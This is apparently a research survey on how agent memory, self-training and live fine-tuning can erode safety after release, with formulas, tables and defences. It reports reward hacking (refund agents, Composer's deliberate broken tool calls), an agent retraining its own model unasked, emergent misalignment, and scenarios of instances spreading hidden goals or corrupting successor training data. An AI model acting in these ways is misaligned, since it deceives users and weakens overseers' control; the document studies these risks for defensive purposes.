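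A small memory can be an ordinary text file. The software can then place all of it in the model's instructions, a set-up that Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, describe as mirroring production systems. A larger store needs a search. The usual method runs each note through an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system also turns the current request into a vector q and compares it with the vector m of each memory by cosine similarity:

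cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The numerator is the dot product, the same calculation that attention layers use to compare tokens. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions affect the result. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the request is (3, 4). A memory at (6, 8) points in the same direction and scores 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. A memory at (4, 3) scores 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores 0. The system retrieves the K highest-scoring memories, where the engineers choose K. With K = 2, the model would see the first two.

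A memory can score high and still be false or out of date, because a high score means only that two texts are about similar things. If a user has moved house, the old address and the new one may score about equally for a request to send a parcel. A useful memory can also score low. Dabas and colleagues mention a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer. This implies vegetarianism, so it matters for planning meals, but a comparison of vectors may miss the connection because it takes a step of reasoning.

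Repeatedly merging conversations into a summary makes the search less precise. *RecMem* (2026) explains that the summary becomes broader and more abstract as it absorbs more conversations, so a question about one specific detail no longer matches it well. The paper's remedy is to store the details again as separate, narrow entries.

The software then inserts the retrieved notes into the context window, often under a heading that describes them as lessons or preferences. The model reads them like any other text and must judge from their wording how much weight to give them, but the wording may no longer include the original setting. Dabas and colleagues tested three widely used memory frameworks and found that they frequently stripped preferences of their personal context and stored them as general instructions. For example, a complaint about slow service in restaurants might become a note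 that the user values speed.

### A coding agent that refused less often

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience from ordinary work can weaken a model's refusals. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that reviews its past attempts and draws strategies from them. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent worked through 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, in three rounds. The researchers then put the resulting notes in the model's context and asked it to write malware, using the 160 requests in the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

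The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Harmful completions rose from one request (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, the model neither refused nor produced what counted as a successful attack, presumably because its code was incomplete or useless.

This is some of the best evidence for the strong form of the first premise, since a careful tester of the released version would have seen a refusal rate of almost 100%. The notes came from fixing bugs, so someone checking them for dangerous content would probably have found none.

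But the comparison changed more than the agent's experience. The original prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant, while the later one added the notes and encouraged the model to learn from previous successful software tasks. The test had no condition with equally long notes on another subject, so the encouragement or the sheer amount of coding text may account for part of the drop in refusals. Shao and colleagues report this test for only one model. It shows that a model can refuse far less often when given a memory of harmless work, but not which part of the memory causes the change.

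### The refund agent

Shao and colleagues also studied agents whose records link certain actions to high scores. An agent may learn a shortcut from such records and follow it even when it hurts the user or the business. They call this deployment-time reward hacking.

One of their cases is a customer service agent whose prompt defines a successful interaction as one where the customer's satisfaction score reaches 90 or more. Its memory lists how often each action has led to success, along with three successful interactions and three failures. Suppose refunds have a high success rate in these records, and a customer asks what the exchange policy is. The agent should explain the policy, but if it follows its records, it may offer a refund that nobody asked for. The company loses money, but the satisfaction score probably goes up, which makes refunds look even better next time.

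Shao and colleagues built 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the action that had scored well before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini most often. In one medical case, Gemini only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the memory, none of the models did anything unsafe.

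The histories were hand-built, so the 60% figure describes how models respond to a misleading record, not how often an agent would accumulate one. The agent's aim came from the prompt, which had already equated success with a high score. The memory added evidence about how to get one, and that evidence could be accurate.

Shao and colleagues simulated a service desk for 100 rounds to see whether a bad history can arise without anyone writing it. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, played both the agent and the customers, and the agent faced ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first and collapsed at round 60. In the logs for rounds 50 to 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues found a more gradual decline in models that retrained themselves. If a single rewarded mistake can change an agent this abruptly, occasional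 checks may not catch the change before it affects customers.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because ten test requests are a coarse measure. Also, the rating instructions printed in the paper's appendix are for a sales scenario, in which the simulated customer gives high marks only to a seller who lies. If the service desk scenario used similar instructions, the ratings themselves rewarded bad conduct.

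### Preferences that affect the wrong task

An accurate memory can also do harm without any record of scores. Dabas and colleagues tested whether personal preferences affect professional tasks where they don't belong. In one case, a user habitually skims novels. When the agent later has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one.

Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 such scenarios. It combines five personal traits, such as impatience and frugality, with seven professional fields, and has three scenarios for each combination. In every scenario the agent calls a tool and chooses its settings. Dabas and colleagues identified the settings that matter for performance, security or compliance, and counted how many moved to a worse value than the model chose with no memory at all. If P* is the set of critical settings and D the subset that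 got worse, the degradation rate is

r = |D| / |P*|

The drift that a biased memory causes is the degradation rate with that memory minus the rate with neutral memories of the same length and style. Subtracting the neutral rate accounts for the disturbance that any added text can cause, which makes this experiment better controlled than the one with the coding agent.

Across eight models, the degradation rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The effect persisted when one of the three memory frameworks controlled storage and retrieval. A small proportion of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect.

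One model wrote these scenarios and revised them over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a measure of susceptibility and do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. Some of the memories may also have shared words, such as "quick", with the tool's settings. When the biased memories came from a different scenario with no such overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original drift, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%.

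Real tools can have the same weakness. Dabas and colleagues scanned descriptions of 6,062 tools and flagged 10% as susceptible. They then tried to induce drift in a simulated setting with 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a software project public even though it contained code subject to health privacy law.

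Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, when it chose a setting. Biased memories shifted this activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave in the biased way. When they pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model apparently processes a remark about someone's private life much like an instruction. If this also holds for other models, a user can change how an agent does its work without intending to instruct it.

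### Defences and how well they work

The table gives the defences with a direct before-and-after comparison.

| Defence | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the instruction after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Keep a separate list of instructions (Wang and colleagues) | Correct choice on a two-option question about the instruction | about 54% | 93–96% |
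| Reinsert the rule after every compaction (Chen) | Rule violations | 30% | 0% |
| Tell the model that memories are only references (Shao and colleagues) | Refusals of malware requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The same | Harmful completions of those requests | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| The same | Unsafe actions in the hand-built cases | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tell the model to ignore irrelevant memories (Dabas and colleagues) | Degradation rate for GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

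The loss of rules during compaction looks like the easiest problem to solve. Chen's method copies the rule back in, which adds about 47 tokens, but someone has to decide in advance which text counts as a rule. In Wang and colleagues' method, a small model reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to a list, which the software attaches to the summary. Both methods work because the rule's wording doesn't pass through the summariser.

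Warnings in the prompt are much less effective. They reduced every harmful effect in the table, but none fully restored the behaviour a model showed without the memory. This may be because models treat memories much like instructions, which then conflict with the warning.

A filter can instead remove irrelevant memories before the model sees them. Dabas and colleagues used a small model for this, and it removed every biased memory in their benchmark, where private life and work were strictly separate. In 50 harder cases, where recognising a relevant memory took several steps of reasoning, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

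Lam and colleagues propose that the system check each note for contradictions with a set of protected facts before saving it. Before using a note, the system would also check its provenance, meaning whether it comes from a trusted source. They have not tested either check, and they acknowledge that a strict check for contradictions might reject a legitimate change, such as a new address. A provenance check would not have stopped the coding agent, since its notes came from its own work.

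Their proposal also lets old memories fade. The weight of a memory depends on the time Δτ since the system last successfully retrieved it:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, the weight falls to 0.37 after 30 days and 0.14 after 60. The system ignores memories whose weight is below a chosen threshold. It would eventually ignore an outdated address, but it might also ignore a serious allergy that hadn't come up for a year.

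To limit semantic drift, Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unchangeable log of the original conversations and regularly correcting the notes against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach Tε after T rewrites. If the system corrects its notes every N rewrites, the error stays below about Nε plus any error the correction leaves. With a correction every 20 rewrites, the limit is the same after 10,000 rewrites as after 100.

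This is the closest thing to a proof that a growing memory can be a bounded update, but it assumes that the correction works. It also limits only how far the notes drift from the true record. Lam and colleagues measure that drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the two, and notes about mild and very spicy food might still score as similar. More importantly for oversight, the limit doesn't apply to the system's behaviour. The refund agent's notes could match the log perfectly and still lead it to give away money.

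Other researchers try to detect the harmful memory itself. Attackers can also plant memories deliberately, including through web pages that an agent reads. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that reading a memory's content isn't enough to identify the cause of a bad action, because an odd-looking entry may be harmless and a routine one may be responsible. The direct test is to neutralise one memory, rerun the task from the same point and see whether the action changes. Testing K retrieved memories this way takes K extra runs at every step, which is too slow for a live product. Pan and colleagues therefore do the reruns in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results. They report that this model identifies harmful memories accurately, but their tests concentrate on deliberate attacks. It is unclear how well the method would find a lesson that nobody planted but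 that generalises badly.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, look for drift using only the record of prompts and responses, without examining individual memories. They measure how much each message reduces uncertainty about the next. They state that this is not yet a validated detector, and they have not measured how many faults it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

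Removing the memory is the remedy with the clearest result. In the hand-built cases, it reduced every model's unsafe actions to zero, as one would expect if the weights had never changed. But the user also loses everything useful in the memory, unless the system has kept earlier versions and someone knows which of them predates the problem. That version is harder to find when several instances write to the same store.

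## Changing the weights after release

Deleting a bad memory restores the released model, but nobody can remove a single bad lesson from the weights. The developer can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, but that also discards anything useful the model has learned since.

In periodic fine-tuning, a developer collects data for weeks or months, trains a new version and tests it before release. The big chatbots improve this way. In online fine-tuning, the developer trains on data from people using the current version and can replace that version within hours. In self-generated training, the model writes its own exercises or study notes, so no person chooses the individual examples. A system can combine these methods, for instance by training every night on tasks it derived from that day's work.

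Many experiments on weight changes use LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added numbers, called an adapter. A developer can remove the adapter or give each customer a different one.

### How training on one task affects another

A single step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

θ' = θ − η∇L_new

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and L_new is the loss on the new data, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the desired answers. The gradient ∇L_new gives the rate at which this loss rises as each weight increases, and η is the learning rate.

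Now let L_safe be the same kind of loss for behaviour that the developer wants to keep, such as refusing to write malware. For a small step, the change in L_safe is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights:

L_safe(θ') − L_safe(θ) ≈ ∇L_safe · (θ' − θ) = −η ∇L_safe · ∇L_new

If the dot product is positive, both losses fall and the new training makes refusals more likely. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a step that improves performance on the new task makes safe behaviour worse. In a model with only two weights, with η = 0.01 and ∇L_new = (3, 1), a ∇L_safe of (2, 1) gives a dot product of 7, and the safety loss falls by 0.07. If ∇L_safe is (−2, 1) instead, the dot product is −5 and the safety loss rises by 0.05.

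This can happen even when the new data contains nothing harmful. For example, training an agent to finish every task might make it more compliant in general, and so less likely to refuse.

The formula describes one small step. Both gradients change over a long run, so a conflict can appear later even if there was none at the start. The formula is also of little use once the developer has trained safe behaviour as far as it will go. At that point L_safe is at a minimum and ∇L_safe is zero, so the dot product is zero whatever the new data contains. The largest remaining term is ½η² gᵀHg, where g is ∇L_new and H describes how L_safe curves around its minimum. This term is never negative, so a small step can only raise the safety loss or leave it unchanged. Continued training therefore tends to weaken safe behaviour unless something preserves it.

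### A model that writes its own study notes

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or dispositions when new training overwrites them. A system that keeps updating its weights risks some forgetting with each update. MIT researchers measured both what their self-training system, SEAL, learned and what it forgot.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a short passage to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote notes listing the implications of the passage. Software then fine-tuned the model on the passage and the notes, and tested it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

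The model also learned to write better notes. It wrote five sets for each of 50 passages, and Zweiger and colleagues tested each set by training a copy of the model on it. For each passage, they kept the set that led to the best answers and trained the model to write similar notes. After two rounds, its notes worked better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly.

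| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages in one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and its own notes, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model learned almost nothing from the passage alone, so the gain came from restating its content in other ways. SEAL's result was lower with 200 passages, which Zweiger and colleagues think is probably due to interference between gradients.

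In another test, a model with a billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC-AGI. After practice, 29 of its 40 attempts (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

To measure forgetting, the researchers gave SEAL one passage after another, updated its weights after each and retested it on the earlier ones. Its scores on those earlier passages declined gradually over eight updates but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so a system with such protection might forget less. But a product that learned every day would pass eight updates in just over a week, and the test covered only facts the model had just learned, not its older dispositions.

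SEAL also takes a lot of computing power. Each round of practice took 750 trial trainings and about six hours on two data-centre processors. Every passage came with prepared questions, which were used to judge the model's notes. Documents from real work rarely come with such questions, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them itself. The developer would then give up control of the reward as well as the data, though a person could still read the notes before the model trained on them.

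### What self-training does to refusals

Shao and colleagues, who found that a coding agent refused less often when it could use its memory, also tested three systems before and after self-training to see whether they still behaved safely. In Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks to practise on. SEAgent, which operates a computer, looks at its recent failures and sets itself progressively harder tasks.

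All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models became less safe on standard tests covering harmful requests, dangerous code and agent conduct. SEAgent got worse in most risk categories tested. It refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the phishing links.

Shao and colleagues also tested two Absolute-Zero models on harmful requests every ten steps during 200 steps of training. Safety declined gradually throughout, so a developer who tested often could stop the training early.

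The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, as one would expect from the gradient formula. It is less clear that self-training caused the decline. Earlier work had already found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Shao and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the same models trained for equally long on human-written tasks. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started from base versions, which hadn't had the post-training that normally teaches refusals, so they had less refusal behavior to lose. AgentGen's starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, had received that training, so its decline is better evidence about released products.

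Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a maintenance agent assigned to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained the model that ran both the application and the agent itself, although nobody had asked it to train anything.

### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

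Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The bad code alone can't explain the effect, and what the examples imply about their writer's intentions seems to matter.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data. Models trained on correct answers in the same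 fields did not become misaligned in this way.

The proportion of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model, the data and the test. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's proportion from 0% to 40.7% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Other researchers have produced the effect with a very small change to the model, using the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix.

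Wang and colleagues explain why the effect is so broad through personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate from its pre-training text. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that is strongest in pre-training documents when morally questionable characters are speaking. Adding this pattern to the unmodified GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them give fewer. On this account, a villainous persona makes all 6,000 bad answers more probable, so training strengthens the persona, which then affects the model's answers on every other topic too. This account is plausible and has good experimental support, but Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. Rival accounts emphasise the context that the data implies or properties of the training process.

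Domingues and colleagues also built the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test items from the same field as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r' the rate afterwards, the score is

Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

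This measures how much of the possible worsening took place. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture in which LoRA could adjust the attention part of only 16 of the 64 layers, so its low score may overstate its resistance. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and a second run might give different results.

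Deception increased in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8-27B. A developer who relied on the eight questions that researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment would have missed the effects of training on insecure code. Averaged over the eight models, this training gave a rate of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. It reports that narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment, but that the results were highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. Some of the apparent change of character may therefore come from the choice of data and tests, though the large effects across many models make it unlikely that all of it does.

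### Protecting earlier behaviour

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing examples of the old behaviour into the new training. With weight λ on the old examples, the update follows ∇L_new + λ∇L_safe, and the safety loss changes by about

−η (∇L_safe · ∇L_new + λ‖∇L_safe‖²)

The last term always lowers the safety loss. In the two-weight example with conflicting gradients, the dot product was −5, and ‖∇L_safe‖² is (−2)² + 1² = 5. With λ = 1 the two cancel and the safety loss stays level, while with a smaller λ it still rises. But replay protects only behaviour that the old examples represent, and a developer can't include an example of everything a model should never do.

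In a test close to replay, *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat as half of the data. Only one model showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%, and the paper attributes this limited effect to the chat data. However, diluting bad data isn't a dependable defence. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, bad health advice caused mild misalignment even when it made up only a quarter of the data, though insecure code had to make up three quarters.

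A developer can also penalise distance from the tested version. If θ₀ is the list of tested weights, training then minimises

L_new(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty adds a pull of μ(θ − θ₀) back towards the tested weights, and this pull grows as the model moves away from them. This is the most direct way to bound a change to the weights. However, it limits only how far the weights move, and the MIT experiment with GPT-6 Astra showed that a tiny edit can change behaviour a great deal. A penalty on changes in the model's answers limits behaviour more directly, but only on the questions used in the comparison. According to Domingues and colleagues, penalties of this general kind and safety constraints for LoRA reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it.

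The gradient formula suggests a more targeted fix, removing the harmful part of each update. Zweiger and colleagues mention a related idea as a possible remedy for SEAL's forgetting. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a version of this fix. Blocking a small set of persona directions in the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, but removing the same directions from the weight gradient left it at 26.6%. Training apparently produced the same activity through other weight changes. Editing the weights after fine-tuning didn't remove the disposition either. An update that avoids the obviously harmful direction may therefore still be harmful.

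On-policy training may also help, because the model learns from answers it has just produced, which were already fairly likely, so its weights usually need to change less than when it imitates someone else's text. But models trained this way can still become less safe, as Absolute-Zero did when learning from its own attempts. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding its own wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. They found that earlier safety training gave some protection, since a version of o3-mini without it became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. Safety training made little difference in ordinary fine-tuning on written answers.

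If prevention fails, the developer can try to repair the model. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Shao and colleagues had much less success with a self-trained model. A short round of safety training raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Brief bad training on one subject may be easier to reverse than a long run of self-training. *An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution. Repair in its experiments also seemed almost immediate at first, but most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the training answers. With the lengths equalised, the models could be misaligned and repaired repeatedly.

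Standard tests can also miss problems that remain in a repaired model. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models passed these tests after an intervention but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain contextual cues.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already trains models on live use. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day, each of which could show whether a user accepted a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

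0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance gains it 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses it 0.15.

To increase the average reward J, Cursor uses the policy gradient, where π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward:

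∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

Actions with a high reward become more probable, and actions with a negative reward become less probable. The average, E, has to be over actions that the current model chose. Once an update changes the model, the old data no longer matches it exactly, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. In 2025, releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

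*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can ship in a day. Cursor's own figures from a live comparison show modest improvements, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits staying in the code and users sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

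Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor initially threw away examples with invalid tool calls. Composer began making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

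Jackson and colleagues argue, with some reason, that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training, and Cursor reports unexpected cases in Composer 2.5 after large-scale training on synthetic tasks. But complaints didn't stop the clarifying questions, which Cursor found by tracking how often the model edited code. Users would have even less reason to report a trick that pleased them, such as code that runs right away but has a security hole.

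Cursor no longer picks the training examples one by one, but it still controls the reward, the tests and the decision to release. Training oversight therefore still reaches its live training. However, on-policy training works better the faster new versions ship, which leaves less time for tests. Jackson and colleagues name only one test, CursorBench, and don't mention any test of refusals.

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests adding a small amount of character training before each day's new version. Character training teaches a model the values and conduct its developer wants, and here it would work much like replay. Shao and colleagues achieved limited repair, which suggests that a small amount may not be enough.

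### Does ordinary use resemble the bad data?

Researchers made the datasets that cause emergent misalignment by filling them with wrong or dangerous answers, whereas ordinary use produces mostly reasonable ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared once 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers and found almost no effect. At face value, these results are reassuring for a product whose users mostly reward honest, competent work.

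There are reasons not to take it entirely at face value. Wang and colleagues found that the internal pattern they associate with a toxic persona grew stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. They also found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people made it slightly incoherent and somewhat misaligned after only five to ten steps. In a version without safety training, fine-tuning on such text amplified an existing tendency to suggest suicide.

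Reward hacking is probably the closest link between laboratory research and live products. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive, hallucinated more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which reward hacking during a company's production training did lead to broad misalignment. Composer's broken tool calls were a small-scale case of reward hacking, and Cursor corrected them. It isn't known whether the broken calls affected anything else Composer did.

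*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats the problem as one of incentives. It compares learning on the job to another phase of post-training, with whatever makes the system succeed at that job as the objective. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. The essay's example from AI research is an experiment by a different Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

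That task wouldn't look alarming in a log of ordinary use, and many students would reward the agent for doing it. It resembles the insecure code in that the agent earns its reward by producing work that hides something from its recipient. But the student asked for this and isn't the one being deceived, whereas the insecure code put the model's own user at risk. The control with the security course suggests that these differences in apparent purpose matter a great deal. The essay presents the experiment as an example of poor incentives and doesn't claim that the agent's values changed.

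If the training did generalise, it would be more likely to increase deception than to produce the open malice seen in the GPT-4o experiment, judging by the model that cheated on coding problems. Students might not notice, because the agent would still do their homework well.

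## Spread of learned behaviour between copies of a model

While the weights stay frozen, what an instance learns is normally lost when its session ends or stays in the memory saved for one user. If instances can pass on what they learn, a bad habit too rare to show up in tests could become common. Resetting one instance also wouldn't help for long if it then read the same material again.

How common the habit becomes depends on R, the average number of further instances that each affected instance affects. If the habit arises by itself in a share a of instances and R is below 1, the total share is

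a + aR + aR² + … = a / (1 − R)

R is the average number of other instances to which each instance with a habit passes it on. If a habit arises independently in one instance in 10,000 and R is 0.5, it ends up in two in 10,000. If R is above 1, the habit keeps spreading until it runs out of instances or someone stops it, however rare it was at first. R is hard to measure in practice, but this calculation shows why the ease of passing on a habit can matter more than how often it arises.

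### Channels between instances

Several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already work on a project from the same file of standing instructions, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls an early example of shared memory. A useful note about running the tests reaches every instance that opens the file, and so does a bad shortcut. Instances may also imitate practices that no note describes, such as skipping a security check in code. This spread normally stays within the project, and reviewers can reject changes.

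Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the possibility that a disposition could also spread through text that shows no sign of it. The post compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's seemingly unrelated output. It calls the concern speculative and says that any serious misbehaviour this caused in current models would probably be noticeable, even if the spread was not.

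A shared memory store can spread learned behaviour more widely, because an instance can retrieve a note that another wrote during an unrelated task. Giving each user a separate store prevents this. The developer can also delete harmful entries if the store holds text, or clear the store periodically if it holds anything else.

Learned behaviour can spread through public web pages between instances that share no files. An instance or its user posts something, other instances find it through a search, and later models may train on it. The first instance needs permission to post or a person willing to post for it. Developers can keep pages they know about out of the training data.

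Pooled weight updates can spread the most learned behaviour, since they change the model itself. If the developer trains on recent documents and conversations every few days, an instance could leave text for later versions to absorb. People have more control when the developer instead rewards good answers, because they decide what to reinforce. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that an instance would then have to manipulate its own training to pass on anything specific. The developer can also test each update before releasing it.

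An agent with enough access could create an unintended channel for spreading what it has learned. It might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside an AI company, then edit other instances' instructions or tamper with the servers that run them. Companies isolate agents and review code changes to prevent this, but models are getting better at finding security flaws. Outside the company, an agent could copy the files that define its personality and start new agents that read them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as one way text memory could be more dangerous than learning in the weights, because copying a few files is much easier than stealing a model.

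### Goals that give an instance a reason to spread them

Alex Mallen, who wrote both posts for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that long-term goals are especially likely to spread if gaining influence would advance them. An instance with such a goal can achieve much more if later instances share it, so it has a reason to persuade them. An instance that only cares about finishing today's task does not. Long-term goals could therefore make up a larger share of the goals that spread than of those that arise. Many of them would be dangerous, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti (2022) made an earlier version of this claim in *Machines vs Memes Part 3*, arguing that power-seeking agents could pass on their power-seeking to other agents under mild conditions.

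In Mallen's example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. In most sessions it only replaces some filler tokens with more pleasant ones. Occasionally it also writes a note in a memory that people can't read, urging later instances to care more about AI welfare. The concern could eventually become strong enough for the model to secretly corrupt its successor's training data.

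A model like this could pass its tests before release without deceiving anyone, because almost no instance would have the goal yet. That makes this route easier than scheming from the start, which would require a model to hide its aims through most of its training and testing. Mallen considers the spread of misaligned goals after release the most plausible way for near-term systems to become consistently hostile, though he thinks it is quite unlikely with current models.

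### Would such goals arise and spread unnoticed?

Mallen suggests that a model might develop a long-term goal from an unusually ambitious task or from reflecting on what it wants. When he first made the argument, he called the risk speculative and said there were no clear examples.

A critic in the Alignment Forum discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that such goals would prevail. If a system keeps the memories that earn rewards, notes that earn them immediately should outcompete notes that serve a distant plan. Judging memories by their value to a six-month project would also allow few rounds of selection. The critic therefore expects careless work and cheating to spread first, because these faults already appear in training. The critic also thinks it is very hard to find text that would turn a current model into a schemer while its weights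 stay fixed, even with a deliberate search.

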